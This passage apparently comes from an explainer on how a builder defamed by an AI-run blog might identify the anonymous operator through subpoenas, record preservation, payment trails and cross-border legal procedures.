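It is unclear how courts would weigh an operator's right to anonymity if she never read the post. The builder could argue that she has little claim to protection as a speaker, since she expressed no opinion about him. Her lawyer could answer that an order to identify her would also link her to everything else on the site, some of which she may have written herself.

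Even a successful subpoena may not identify the operator. The blogging service might have only an email address and the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) from which somebody logged in. The builder then needs a second subpoena to the email company or internet provider. If the woman opened a throwaway email account through a service that hides her connection, those companies may not know her name either. Internet providers often delete their connection records within months, so he should ask them early to preserve what they have. A payment for the server or the model is often the best remaining lead, but an operator who runs a downloaded model on her own computer doesn't pay a model provider.

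Tracing an operator takes even longer when the search crosses a border. A US federal statute allows people with a case abroad to ask an American court for evidence, so a builder in Germany could seek the records of an American blogging service. An American builder who traces the account to an internet provider overseas usually has to ask that country's courts for help, which can take longer than the provider keeps its records. If he finds the operator and wins damages, a foreign court may refuse to enforce the American judgment.
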